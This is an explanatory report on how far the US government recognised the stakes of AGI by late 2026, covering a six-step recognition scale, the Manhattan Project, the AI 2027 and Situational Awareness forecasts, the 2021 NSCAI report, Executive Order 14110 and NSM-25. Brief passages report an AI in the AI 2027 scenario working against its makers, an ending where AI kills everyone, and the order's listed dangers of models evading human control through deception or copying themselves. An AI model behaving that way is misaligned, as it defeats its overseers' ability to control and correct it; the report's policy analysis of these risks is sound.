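# How far the US government had recognised the stakes of AGI by the end of 2026

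## What would count as recognising the stakes of AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost all cognitive work. American companies have led the attempt to build it. Since 2021 American officials have written extensively about AI in commission reports, presidential orders, laws and budgets, mostly as an industry or as military equipment. In some of these documents they have raised the larger possibility that AGI would let one state overpower all the others. A government can spend heavily on AI without believing this, so judging how far the US government had recognised the stakes by the end of 2026 requires a definition of the stakes and a way to measure recognition.

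### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. Fortune (2025) described it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, which leaves open how to test for it. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defined it as technology that can carry out and automate complex knowledge work at least as well as people do. An official who says "AGI" may mean either of these, or only a very capable chatbot. Where a document defines the term, that definition matters more than the use of the word.

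In research usage, superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the term, included breadth in his definition because chess programs already beat every human at chess but are not thought to threaten the balance of power. The US executive branch, by contrast, has used the capitalised "Super Intelligence" since 29 September 2026 in place of "artificial intelligence", for systems of any ability.

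A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available at the time. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights are expensive to produce but easy to steal by comparison. AI 2027, a fictional but detailed forecast that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a theft of about three terabytes of weights, taken in fragments from some 25 servers in under two hours. Companies also have algorithmic secrets, meaning their training methods, and an employee can pass on many of these in conversation.

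Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Developers measure it in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute comes from chips, and a government can count chips or block their export, but it can hardly do either with ideas.

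### What would make AGI decisive

Bostrom's book also describes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that the advantage depends on who else is around, so a weapon that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. It also notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps even safety from every present and future attack. For example, if two states can each ruin the other, neither has a decisive advantage.

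For governments, the equivalent idea is a decisive strategic asset, a capability that would let the first state to hold it dominate its rivals before they could catch up. It is hard to judge whether a lead would last long enough for that. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the first successful Soviet test in 1949. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) calls this monopoly short-lived. The two countries did not go to war in those four years, so it is unknown whether Washington could have used the monopoly to dominate its rivals.

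Those who think AGI would be different usually point to a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leader's systems help to build their successors, and a small lead grows. *AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, expresses this as a multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress. The leading American company in the scenario reaches a multiplier of 50 in September 2027, at which point two months would produce about 100 months' worth of research at the ordinary human pace. A rival two months behind would then be about eight years behind in methods. This estimate is crude, because the rival's AI speeds up its research too, chips do not multiply at the same rate, and, according to the scenario's own notes, research has diminishing returns. But it shows why people who accept the feedback loop care about a lead of a few months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational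 Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series he wrote after leaving OpenAI, expected superintelligence to give its holder a decisive economic and military advantage. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he put AGI in a category "more like nukes than the internet".

People often mistake two weaker beliefs for the belief that AGI would be decisive. Plenty of officials believe AI matters for the economy. They want American firms to sell the best products and other American firms to adopt them, and they count exports as a success, because coming second would reduce the country's income and, to some extent, its influence. Officials may also believe AI is a useful military tool. They buy it for targeting, logistics or intelligence analysis, and expect to answer an enemy's better tools with greater numbers, allies or next year's purchases. Officials who hold only these weaker beliefs have little reason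 to care which month a rival develops AGI, but those who believe AGI would be decisive have to care a great deal and regard the theft of model weights as close to losing a war.

Officials show that they recognise the stakes more by what they will give up, such as export revenue, the convenience of open research or the goodwill of AI companies, than by the words they use, since politicians also speak of "races" and "dominance" in energy and shipbuilding.

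### Official papers and what they bind

Official statements also differ in legal force, and a strong sentence in a weak kind of document commits nobody.

| Kind of paper | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory commission's report | A panel that Congress or the president set up | Nobody | Officials can simply ignore it |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies, within powers that the Constitution or a statute gives the president | Any later president can revoke it |
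| National security memorandum | The president | The departments that deal with defence, intelligence and foreign affairs | Any later president can revoke it |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | The agencies, firms and people it covers | Congress repeals it, it expires, or a court strikes it down |
| Budget line | Congress, in a spending law | The agency that receives the money, which must spend it on the stated purpose | The money usually runs out after a fixed period |

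A commission's report is not binding, but members of Congress sometimes copy its recommendations into bills. A president may keep a national security memorandum partly or wholly secret. A statute can contain a "sense of Congress" clause, which states an opinion without requiring anything. The president's annual budget is a request to Congress. An authorising law, such as the yearly defence policy act, permits a programme and may name a sum for it, but the Treasury pays only when Congress also passes an appropriation. A programme can therefore exist in law for years without funding.

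The Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War, is the law a president could most readily use to intervene in an AI company. It lets the president make firms accept national defence orders and fill them ahead of others, direct scarce materials and services, offer loans or purchases to expand supply, and demand information about what firms can produce. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so nationalisation, meaning state ownership or direct state command of AI developers, would need another legal basis. The Supreme Court blocked President Truman when he tried to seize the country's steel mills on his own authority in 1952.

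### Six steps of recognition

This report divides recognition into six steps, from a passing reference to a state programme. Each has a test that an outsider can in principle apply.

1. Mention. An official body names AGI or superintelligence, or describes it unmistakably, as something that may arrive. The test is whether the passage would still make sense if "AI" meant only today's products. If it would, nobody has mentioned AGI.
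2. Assessment. Officials commission a judgement of when AGI might come and what it would do to the balance of power. The test is whether some named body owes the government an answer.
3. Assigned office. A person or unit has AGI as its job. The test is who would have to explain themselves if AGI took the government by surprise.
4. Dedicated money. Congress or an agency sets aside funds for AGI in particular. The test is whether the sum would disappear if officials concluded that AGI was not coming.
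5. Protection. The government itself guards weights, methods and key staff against foreign states. The test is whether the standard of secrecy is an official requirement or the company's choice.
6. Control. Officials decide what developers build, who may use it and when work stops. The test is whether an official can refuse a training run or a release and have the law behind the refusal.

A government may reach these levels in a different order, for example by guarding the laboratories before anyone has written an assessment. A large AI budget does not by itself show that a government belongs on the scale, because the money might go to battlefield software that has nothing to do with AGI.

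### The scale applied to the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the usual comparison. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The bomb is also the best-documented case of a government going from the first step to the last.

In a private letter dated 2 August 1939, written with the help of the émigré physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt took more than two months to see the economist Alexander Sachs, who brought the letter. When they met on 11 October, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the cost, but Sachs persuaded him at breakfast the next morning. On 19 October Roosevelt told Einstein that he had set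 up a committee of civilian and military members to study uranium, so mention and assessment had taken eleven weeks.

Progress then slowed. Aschenbrenner, who uses the same history to show how governments come to recognise what is at stake, notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. Szilard thought official slowness delayed the project by at least a year. Officials had some excuse, because the physics was unsettled. By March 1940, Gosling writes, researchers at Columbia and Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235. This made uranium a promising source of power, but a bomb would need a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to test whether one was possible. The next step came on 27 June 1940, according to the National Park Service, when the government created the National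 Defense Research Committee to organise science for war, including research on uranium.

The US government made large commitments to the atomic bomb only after a British study, the MAUD report, concluded that one could work. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and development but to come back to him before starting production. In November an American panel under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. On 18 December, eleven days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the committee in charge gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence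 $400,000 for his separation work. On 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned Compton's findings to Bush with a handwritten "OK".

Secrecy had by then become policy. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush (1942) reported on 9 March that questions of policy were confined to five people: himself, Vice President Wallace, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff and the chemist James Conant. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that even the vice president did not know about the project, which fits Harry Truman, who held the office in 1945, but not Wallace. The Army formally established its Manhattan District on 18 June 1942. On 28 December, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants and a programme that eventually cost more than $2 billion, of which Bush had itemised $500 million.

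| Step | When the government took it | Months after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Mention and assessment | 19 October 1939, uranium committee | 2.5 |
| Assigned office | 27 June 1940, research committee with uranium in its remit | 11 |
| Dedicated money | 18 December 1941, $400,000 for Lawrence | 28.5 |
| Protection | 19 January 1942, papers to stay in Bush's safe | 29.5 |
| Control | 18 June 1942, Army district | 34.5 |

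Assigning events to steps takes some judgement. Fermi's $6,000 was public money for uranium, but it was a small sum for finding out whether there was anything to fund, so it belongs with assessment. However such cases are settled, the steps are unevenly spaced. Nearly eighteen months passed between the office and the first substantial money, while the last three steps came within six months. Pearl Harbor explains only part of that rush, because Bush had been told to hurry two months before the attack.

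Historians do not agree on when the United States decided to build the bomb. The Park Service gives 19 January 1942, the date of a note from Roosevelt. Reed, a physicist who has written about the note, denies that it was an official go-ahead and reports that Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, in their official history, put the fundamental decision at a meeting on 9 October 1941. According to the Energy Department, "no single decision" created the project. It may be similarly hard to name the day Washington recognised the stakes of AGI.

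The comparison has limits. In 1940 uranium fission had no customers, so the government could become the only buyer of the research without taking it from anybody. AI companies already own their models and sell access to them, so government control would mean overriding private owners. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government project he envisions would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. Secrecy can also hide how far a government has gone. A newspaper reader in the summer of 1942 would have seen no sign of the last three steps, and the public record of the 2020s can likewise show only the minimum.

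### Two forecasts of a government project

Two widely read forecasts predict that the US government will come most of the way to recognising the stakes within a few years. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue by about 2025 or 2026, and scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. Then an AI system gives a frightening demonstration, perhaps by helping novices make biological weapons or breaking into critical infrastructure by itself, or Chinese spies are found to have been inside the leading laboratories. The mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027. Between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site and Congress pays for an enormous computing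 cluster. AI is automating AI research at great speed by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why companies could not manage superintelligence alone. He argues that no private firm can hold off a determined Chinese espionage effort without the intelligence agencies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful military weapon in existence. He also argues that commercial rivals would find it hard to slow down together after an ambiguous safety test, and that only a state can build a coalition of democracies and then press other countries to forgo their own superintelligence projects. He doubts that regulation could keep pace. He does not expect literal nationalisation, though he says it might happen. He thinks a joint venture of cloud providers, laboratories and government is more likely, in which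 the laboratories "voluntarily" agree to merge and have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presents all this as a prediction more than a recommendation, and leaves open whether the government will act a couple of years early or in the middle of the crisis, and whether it will be competent. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that he is also an investor in AI. Kannegieter's reply of August 2024 argued that the claims of imminence rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

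AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. Late in 2026 the Defense Department begins to expand its contracts with the company, but procurement is slow. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model nearly as good as the best human hackers, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president's advisers from the technology industry talk him out of nationalising the company, and he settles for stricter security terms in its contract. China steals the model's weights soon afterwards, so the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project. By May everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. In August the White House tightens chip export restrictions, wiretaps OpenBrain employees and draws up a plan to use the Defense Production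 Act to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the government takes control in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system appears to be working against its makers. The government expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The committee is created eight months after the February briefing, whereas almost three years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb and the creation of the Army's Manhattan District. Throughout, only a few dozen officials know the full abilities of the February model, and most of the government keeps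 underestimating the pace of AI progress.

The AI 2027 scenario has two endings. In one, the government combines the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more resources. In the other, OpenBrain races ahead and its AI eventually kills everyone. AI 2027 concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that its rivals will have to choose between a deal, a war and effective surrender. Even so, Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that he and his colleagues did not expect full nationalisation. He compared the companies' likely position to that of uranium miners.

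When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a November 2025 note. Readers often missed this distinction. A July 2025 update had already added a year and a half to the median estimate for one milestone, an AI that can do all the coding of a top AI company's best engineer.

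Forecasters who gave probabilities have been less sure that the government would lead at all. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop whose central forecast was a 34 per cent chance (90 per cent interval 11 to 61) that a US-government-led project would build the first AI system of the advanced kind the workshop considered. If such a project did, participants put the probability that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it at 46 per cent.

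## What did the 2021 National Security Commission on AI say about AGI?

In August 2018, almost six years before Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, President Trump signed the defence policy act for fiscal year 2019. Section 1051 of the act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend how to advance AI for the country's security and defence. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report lists the subjects Congress wanted covered, including competitiveness, research funding, training, military risk, ethics and data standards. The last was the future evolution of AI, where anything about AGI would most naturally fit.

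Congress and the executive branch nominated the fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. Several other members worked for companies that sold computing to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud division. At least one member, Jason Matheny, knew the arguments about superintelligence well. He had run the intelligence agencies' research arm and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical article published in 2026, describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders. Some members' employers stood to gain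 from its advice, which included closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers.

The commissioners started work in spring 2019 and published two interim reports. They submitted their final report to Congress and President Biden on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021). The final report has more than 700 pages, including eight chapters on defence, eight on technology competition, and draft legislation.

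The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* rests on two convictions. One is that computers' growing ability to do work that had required human intelligence is "world altering". The other is that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, because China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, dated January 2021, described China as already a peer in some areas of research and more advanced in some applications.

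The commissioners thought the government was unprepared mainly because it was slow to use technology that already existed. It had too few digital experts and bought software too slowly, and in the draft they complained that it lagged behind companies even in basic business automation. They feared that human operators without AI could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks.

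### The passage on more general AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter of NSCAI's final report on the state of the technology, has a short part headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It begins by saying that AI had so far shown narrow and deep competencies, fundamentally unlike those of humans. The January draft begins with the same sentence, then explains that people learn without labelled examples, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a great deal of common sense.

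According to the draft, some researchers used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise. The commissioners noted a debate over whether particular breakthroughs would produce human-like abilities or whether AI would widen gradually, skill by skill, but they did not take a side. They wrote that more general AI, if achieved, would have an "enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". They considered breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but wrote that the United States should study such systems and work towards them.

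The draft offers little support for "decades". It cites no survey or forecast, and the only footnote in the passage cites two web articles about companies pursuing AGI. Two pages earlier, the commissioners had warned that the future of AI was hard to forecast, noting that five years before, few people would have predicted systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from human prose. They were referring to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT twenty months after the commission's final report.

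The commission's view of the field was nonetheless conventional for the time. *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, from Stanford's long-running AI100 expert study, described all the best AI applications of 2021 as narrow, although many researchers were pursuing something more general. The final report may also have put more emphasis on danger than the draft did. At least one early reader credited it with acknowledging that AGI could be dangerous and calling for research on value alignment, meaning ways to make an AI system's goals match people's goals.

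NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the detailed plan for the report's eleventh chapter, also includes "Toward more general AI". It is the last of eleven areas listed for federal research funding, though the order may mean nothing. The commissioners asked for work on learning efficiently without supervision, applying common sense, building causal models, self-awareness and self-control, and using knowledge from one task to become proficient at another. They gave this item no budget, deadline or responsible agency.

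The commission chose the eleven areas because they were important but might not attract significant private investment. That turned out to be wrong for more general AI. Transformer reports that Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, which was founded to build AGI. That is thirteen times what the federal government spent on all non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020.

### Electricity, Sputnik and the moon

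In the executive summary, the commission rejected the obvious historical comparisons. It said that AI was not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, that the contest with China was not like the race to the moon, and that AI was not comparable even to electricity. Yet it quoted Thomas Edison's remark that electricity was a "field of fields" that would reorganise the life of the world, and said this captured the future of AI.

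In January the commissioners had been more willing to accept the comparison with electricity. The draft calls AI "a very different kind of general purpose technology" but compares the world's position to Edison's in 1901, two decades after the light bulb. It also explains why they objected to the comparison with the moon race. The Soviet and American space programmes had little contact, whereas American and Chinese researchers shared projects, students and supply chains, and the commissioners thought that cutting all these ties would hurt American companies and basic research. They did cite one precedent from the space age for a new technology agency, the large sums Congress put into the National Science Foundation (NSF) after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

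None of these comparisons is to the atomic bomb. The executive summary mentions nuclear weapons only to recommend that the United States publicly affirm that humans alone can authorise their use, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The choice of comparison affects policy because a country benefits from a technology like electricity by using it widely, but from one like the bomb by getting it first and keeping it from others.

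### The recommendations and their fate

The commissioners wanted the White House to direct technology policy through a Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president, which would write a national technology strategy and oversee its execution. They also proposed doubling federal funding for non-defence AI research every year, from a baseline of about $1 billion in fiscal 2020, to reach $32 billion by fiscal 2026. An independent National Technology Foundation would turn science into working technology, with a budget that would eventually reach $20 billion a year. The National Science Foundation, its intended sister agency, received about $8.5 billion in 2021.

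| Recommendation | Sum or date proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | No sum | Biden left office in January 2025 without creating it |
| Non-defence AI research | $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 | Four senators were still urging Congress to reach this level in May 2024 |
| National Technology Foundation | $20 billion a year by fiscal 2026 | No new agency, but a technology directorate inside the NSF from 2022 |
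| More National AI Research Institutes | 30 more, for $600 million over fiscal 2022–2024 | 25 in total by May 2023, including 7 from 2020 |
| American chip manufacturing, two generations ahead of China | $35 billion | $52.7 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 |
| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | No sum | Rules on advanced chips and equipment from October 2022 |
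| Pentagon ready for AI | 2025, with AI spending up five-fold | Budget requests for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024 |
| US Digital Service Academy to train officials | No sum | No academy by January 2025 |
| Only humans to authorise nuclear use | No sum | A policy statement in 2022, and a joint affirmation by Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 |

Congress had acted on some of the commission's advice before the final report appeared. The defence act for fiscal 2021 contained the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House office to coordinate AI research, gave the NSF's AI institutes a basis in law and set up a task force on a shared national computing resource for researchers. The defence act also authorised subsidies for chip factories, but Congress did not fund them until the CHIPS and Science Act nineteen months later. Many others had also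 called for chip subsidies, and the global chip shortage in 2021 probably did more to persuade Congress than the commission's chapter on microelectronics.

The evidence for the commission's influence is better on export controls. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the October 2022 rules to a small group of people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and the White House science office. The group included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, and the latter two both became technology advisers in the White House. The article says that the 2022 rules covered model weights, but the first American rule on weights dates from January 2025. It also argues against the idea of an AI race with China, so it may overstate how far a few people had spread that idea. Still, Matheny was a commissioner who moved into the White House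 and worked on a policy he had recommended, which is fairly direct evidence of the commission's influence.

The government largely followed the commission's advice on chips, where it could subsidise an industry or restrict a rival. It did not create the new institutions the commission proposed, and research funding stayed well below the recommended levels. The commission's item on more general AI did not specify an agency or a sum, so no government decision shows whether it was followed.

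### An early warning or a report on narrow AI?

The report can be read as an early warning about AGI, because an official commission had named AGI and described its effect on security as enormous while most politicians still associated AI with phones and drones. The executive summary ends by claiming that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which sounds like the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 later described.

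However, the loop in the draft is commercial. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts more users, until a few platforms dominate. The commissioners feared that Chinese platforms would dominate, gather data from people around the world and extend Beijing's methods of control abroad. The argument does not require an AI that can do AI research, and would apply to the search engines and social media of 2021.

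The rest of the report reads more like a description of many narrow tools than a warning about AGI. The draft's table of current uses includes monitoring livestock and predicting when cars need servicing. The commissioners wrote that many of the most important effects would come from working out how to use existing algorithms, some more than a decade old, and that applying AI was "a slog even after the science is settled". They considered the country fortunate that AI was not a strategic surprise, because officials could watch research turn into applications before facing its full consequences for security.

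Reviewers at the time read the report in much the same way, whether or not they liked it. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, its main message was that the Pentagon must adopt AI quickly or risk losing the next big war. *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from CNAS, a think tank close to the defence establishment, welcomed the report as the start of a national strategy for technology in general. The left-wing magazine The Nation was hostile, but its *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* described the commissioners as seeing AI as a breakthrough on the scale of the steam engine or electricity, one that would spare people mental effort as those had spared them physical effort.

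The strongest evidence against reading the report as an early warning about AGI is a sentence in the draft. In it, the commissioners predicted that as AI spread, states would differ less in how sophisticated their technology was than in how they used it and under what rules. Someone who regarded AGI as a decisive strategic asset would be unlikely to write that, since on that view the quality of the best system matters most. The commissioners feared losing to China over about a decade and across the whole economy, but they gave no sign of thinking that a few months' lead in the best model could matter. It is therefore much more plausible that the report was about narrow AI.

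The commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment as one of several ways to protect a narrowing technological lead. The Biden administration later used some of the commission's proposed tools to restrict China's access to chips. Transformer attributes this effort partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, a rationale the commission had barely discussed, and reports that this belief spread among senior officials after ChatGPT's release.

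The commission reached "mention" on the six-step scale, because the passage in the draft contrasts AGI with the AI products of 2021. It comes closest to the next step, "assessment", because it had to tell the government how AI would evolve. But no official had asked when AGI might arrive or how it would change the balance of power, and one unsupported estimate of "decades" is not a judgement on either.

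The commission did not even propose the later steps. The Technology Competitiveness Council would have covered biotechnology, quantum computing and 5G as well as AI, so nobody would have been specifically responsible for AGI. The $32 billion a year would have been just as justified if AGI were impossible. The measures against theft, such as stricter visa vetting and help with cybersecurity, were for chips, universities and companies in general, and the executive summary does not mention the weights of trained models. The commission did not ask for control over developers either. In the draft, it wanted companies and universities to keep making most AI progress, with the government adding money and direction.

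The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which published a memo on AGI in 2025.

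## How did the Biden administration's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum treat frontier AI?

When the National Security Commission on AI closed in October 2021, the United States had no rules written for the most capable AI models. The commission had named AGI but proposed almost nothing specific to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen months later and GPT-4 in March 2023. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. On 24 October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies on how to use, test and protect frontier AI. The order and memorandum set up the government's first processes for dealing with frontier models, but neither mentioned AGI.

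### Which models the order covered

Most of Executive Order 14110 has little to do with frontier models. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's published text, sets out eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the other seven concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. Among the harms of irresponsible use, the order lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition before national security.

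The rules for the most capable models depend on the term "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw material such as text that people have not labelled. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and be useful in many settings. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

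Biden's order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically to enable powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. Otherwise, developers could have avoided the definition by adding safeguards, even though anyone who stole a model's weights could retrain it to remove them.

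The first two examples are about people misusing AI. The third, evading control, comes closest to the usual worries about AGI, but a system could deceive its operators while being far worse than people at most cognitive work. The definition has no category for a system that matches people in all kinds of cognitive work, and neither the definitions nor the reporting rules use the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

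### The 10^26 threshold

Officials cannot easily tell before training which models will be dangerous, so the order used compute as a stand-in. The commerce secretary was to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until those conditions were set, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. AI 2027 estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the order was issued, took 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that threshold.

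For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genomes of viruses, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. In setting it, the government in effect conceded that compute is a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained on the right data can be more dangerous than a much bigger general one. Compute also becomes a poorer guide as better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations. But a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the model will be able to do.

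Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, in a single data centre with fast connections between the machines. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run more slowly than their theoretical maximum, but officials would still have learned who had the equipment to train a covered model within weeks or months.

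### What the government could know and what it could not stop

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, using its power to demand information and not its power to direct production. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to develop one. Companies had to provide:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected training against sophisticated attackers
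- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on these tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, influence events or copy itself. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

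Before the order, officials mostly depended on what companies chose to tell them. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but the promises weren't legally binding. The order required companies to report large training runs to the government while still planning them. It also covered models that were never released, which matters because in scenarios such as AI 2027 the most important models are those that companies use internally to speed up their own research.

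The order's reporting rules did not let the commerce secretary reject a training plan, set a minimum standard of security or delay a release. A company that reported leaving its weights poorly guarded would have complied. So would a company that reported that its new model could help a novice make a pathogen and then put the model on sale the next day. To stop either company, the government would have had to try persuasion or another law.

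In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting permanent, with reports due quarterly, but it had not adopted a final version when Biden left office.

### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. The order had already given NIST much of the work that AISI took over, including guidelines for evaluating dangerous abilities, though its instructions to NIST do not mention an institute. NIST is mainly a measurement laboratory, and its guidance is normally voluntary. AISI therefore began as a group of technical advisers inside NIST, which had no power over AI companies. Congress had not created AISI, so the commerce secretary could change or close it.

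AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that it focused on advanced AI, and frontier models in particular, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart published test results for an Anthropic model that November and an OpenAI model in December.

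The AI Safety Institute let officials check developers' claims with their own tests, which the order's reporting rules did not provide for. But companies could choose whether to submit their models to the institute, whereas the order required them to report.

### The premise of the 2024 memorandum

Biden's 2023 order called for a memorandum on AI and national security. After officials had worked on it for about a year, the White House issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), officials said Biden had wanted the memorandum to keep the country's edge over rivals while protecting American values in the government's own use of AI.

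The memorandum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system whose performance is close to the best of its day, judged by well-established public benchmarks or comparable tests. The 2023 order used a fixed compute threshold, which covers more and more models as chips get cheaper, whereas the memorandum's definition always covers only the leading few, however capable they are. If a company developed AGI, it would be a frontier model just as the best chatbot of 2024 was, and the memorandum gave agencies the same instructions for both.

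According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that advances at the frontier would have significant effects on national security and foreign policy in the near future. Biden's reasons in the memorandum were that algorithms were improving, hardware was becoming more efficient, companies were willing to spend more and training data was expanding, and that these drivers "show little sign of abating". He concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The 2021 commission had put more general AI decades away. The memorandum gives no date, but its reasoning points to continued rapid progress.

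The memorandum warns of consequences less dramatic than a rival gaining a decisive strategic asset, because a government can recover lost ground. If the government failed to adopt AI quickly, it would risk "losing ground to strategic competitors", which would harm American security and weaken human rights and democracy abroad. When Biden described earlier technologies that had given the country a "decisive edge", he named radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, but not the atomic bomb.

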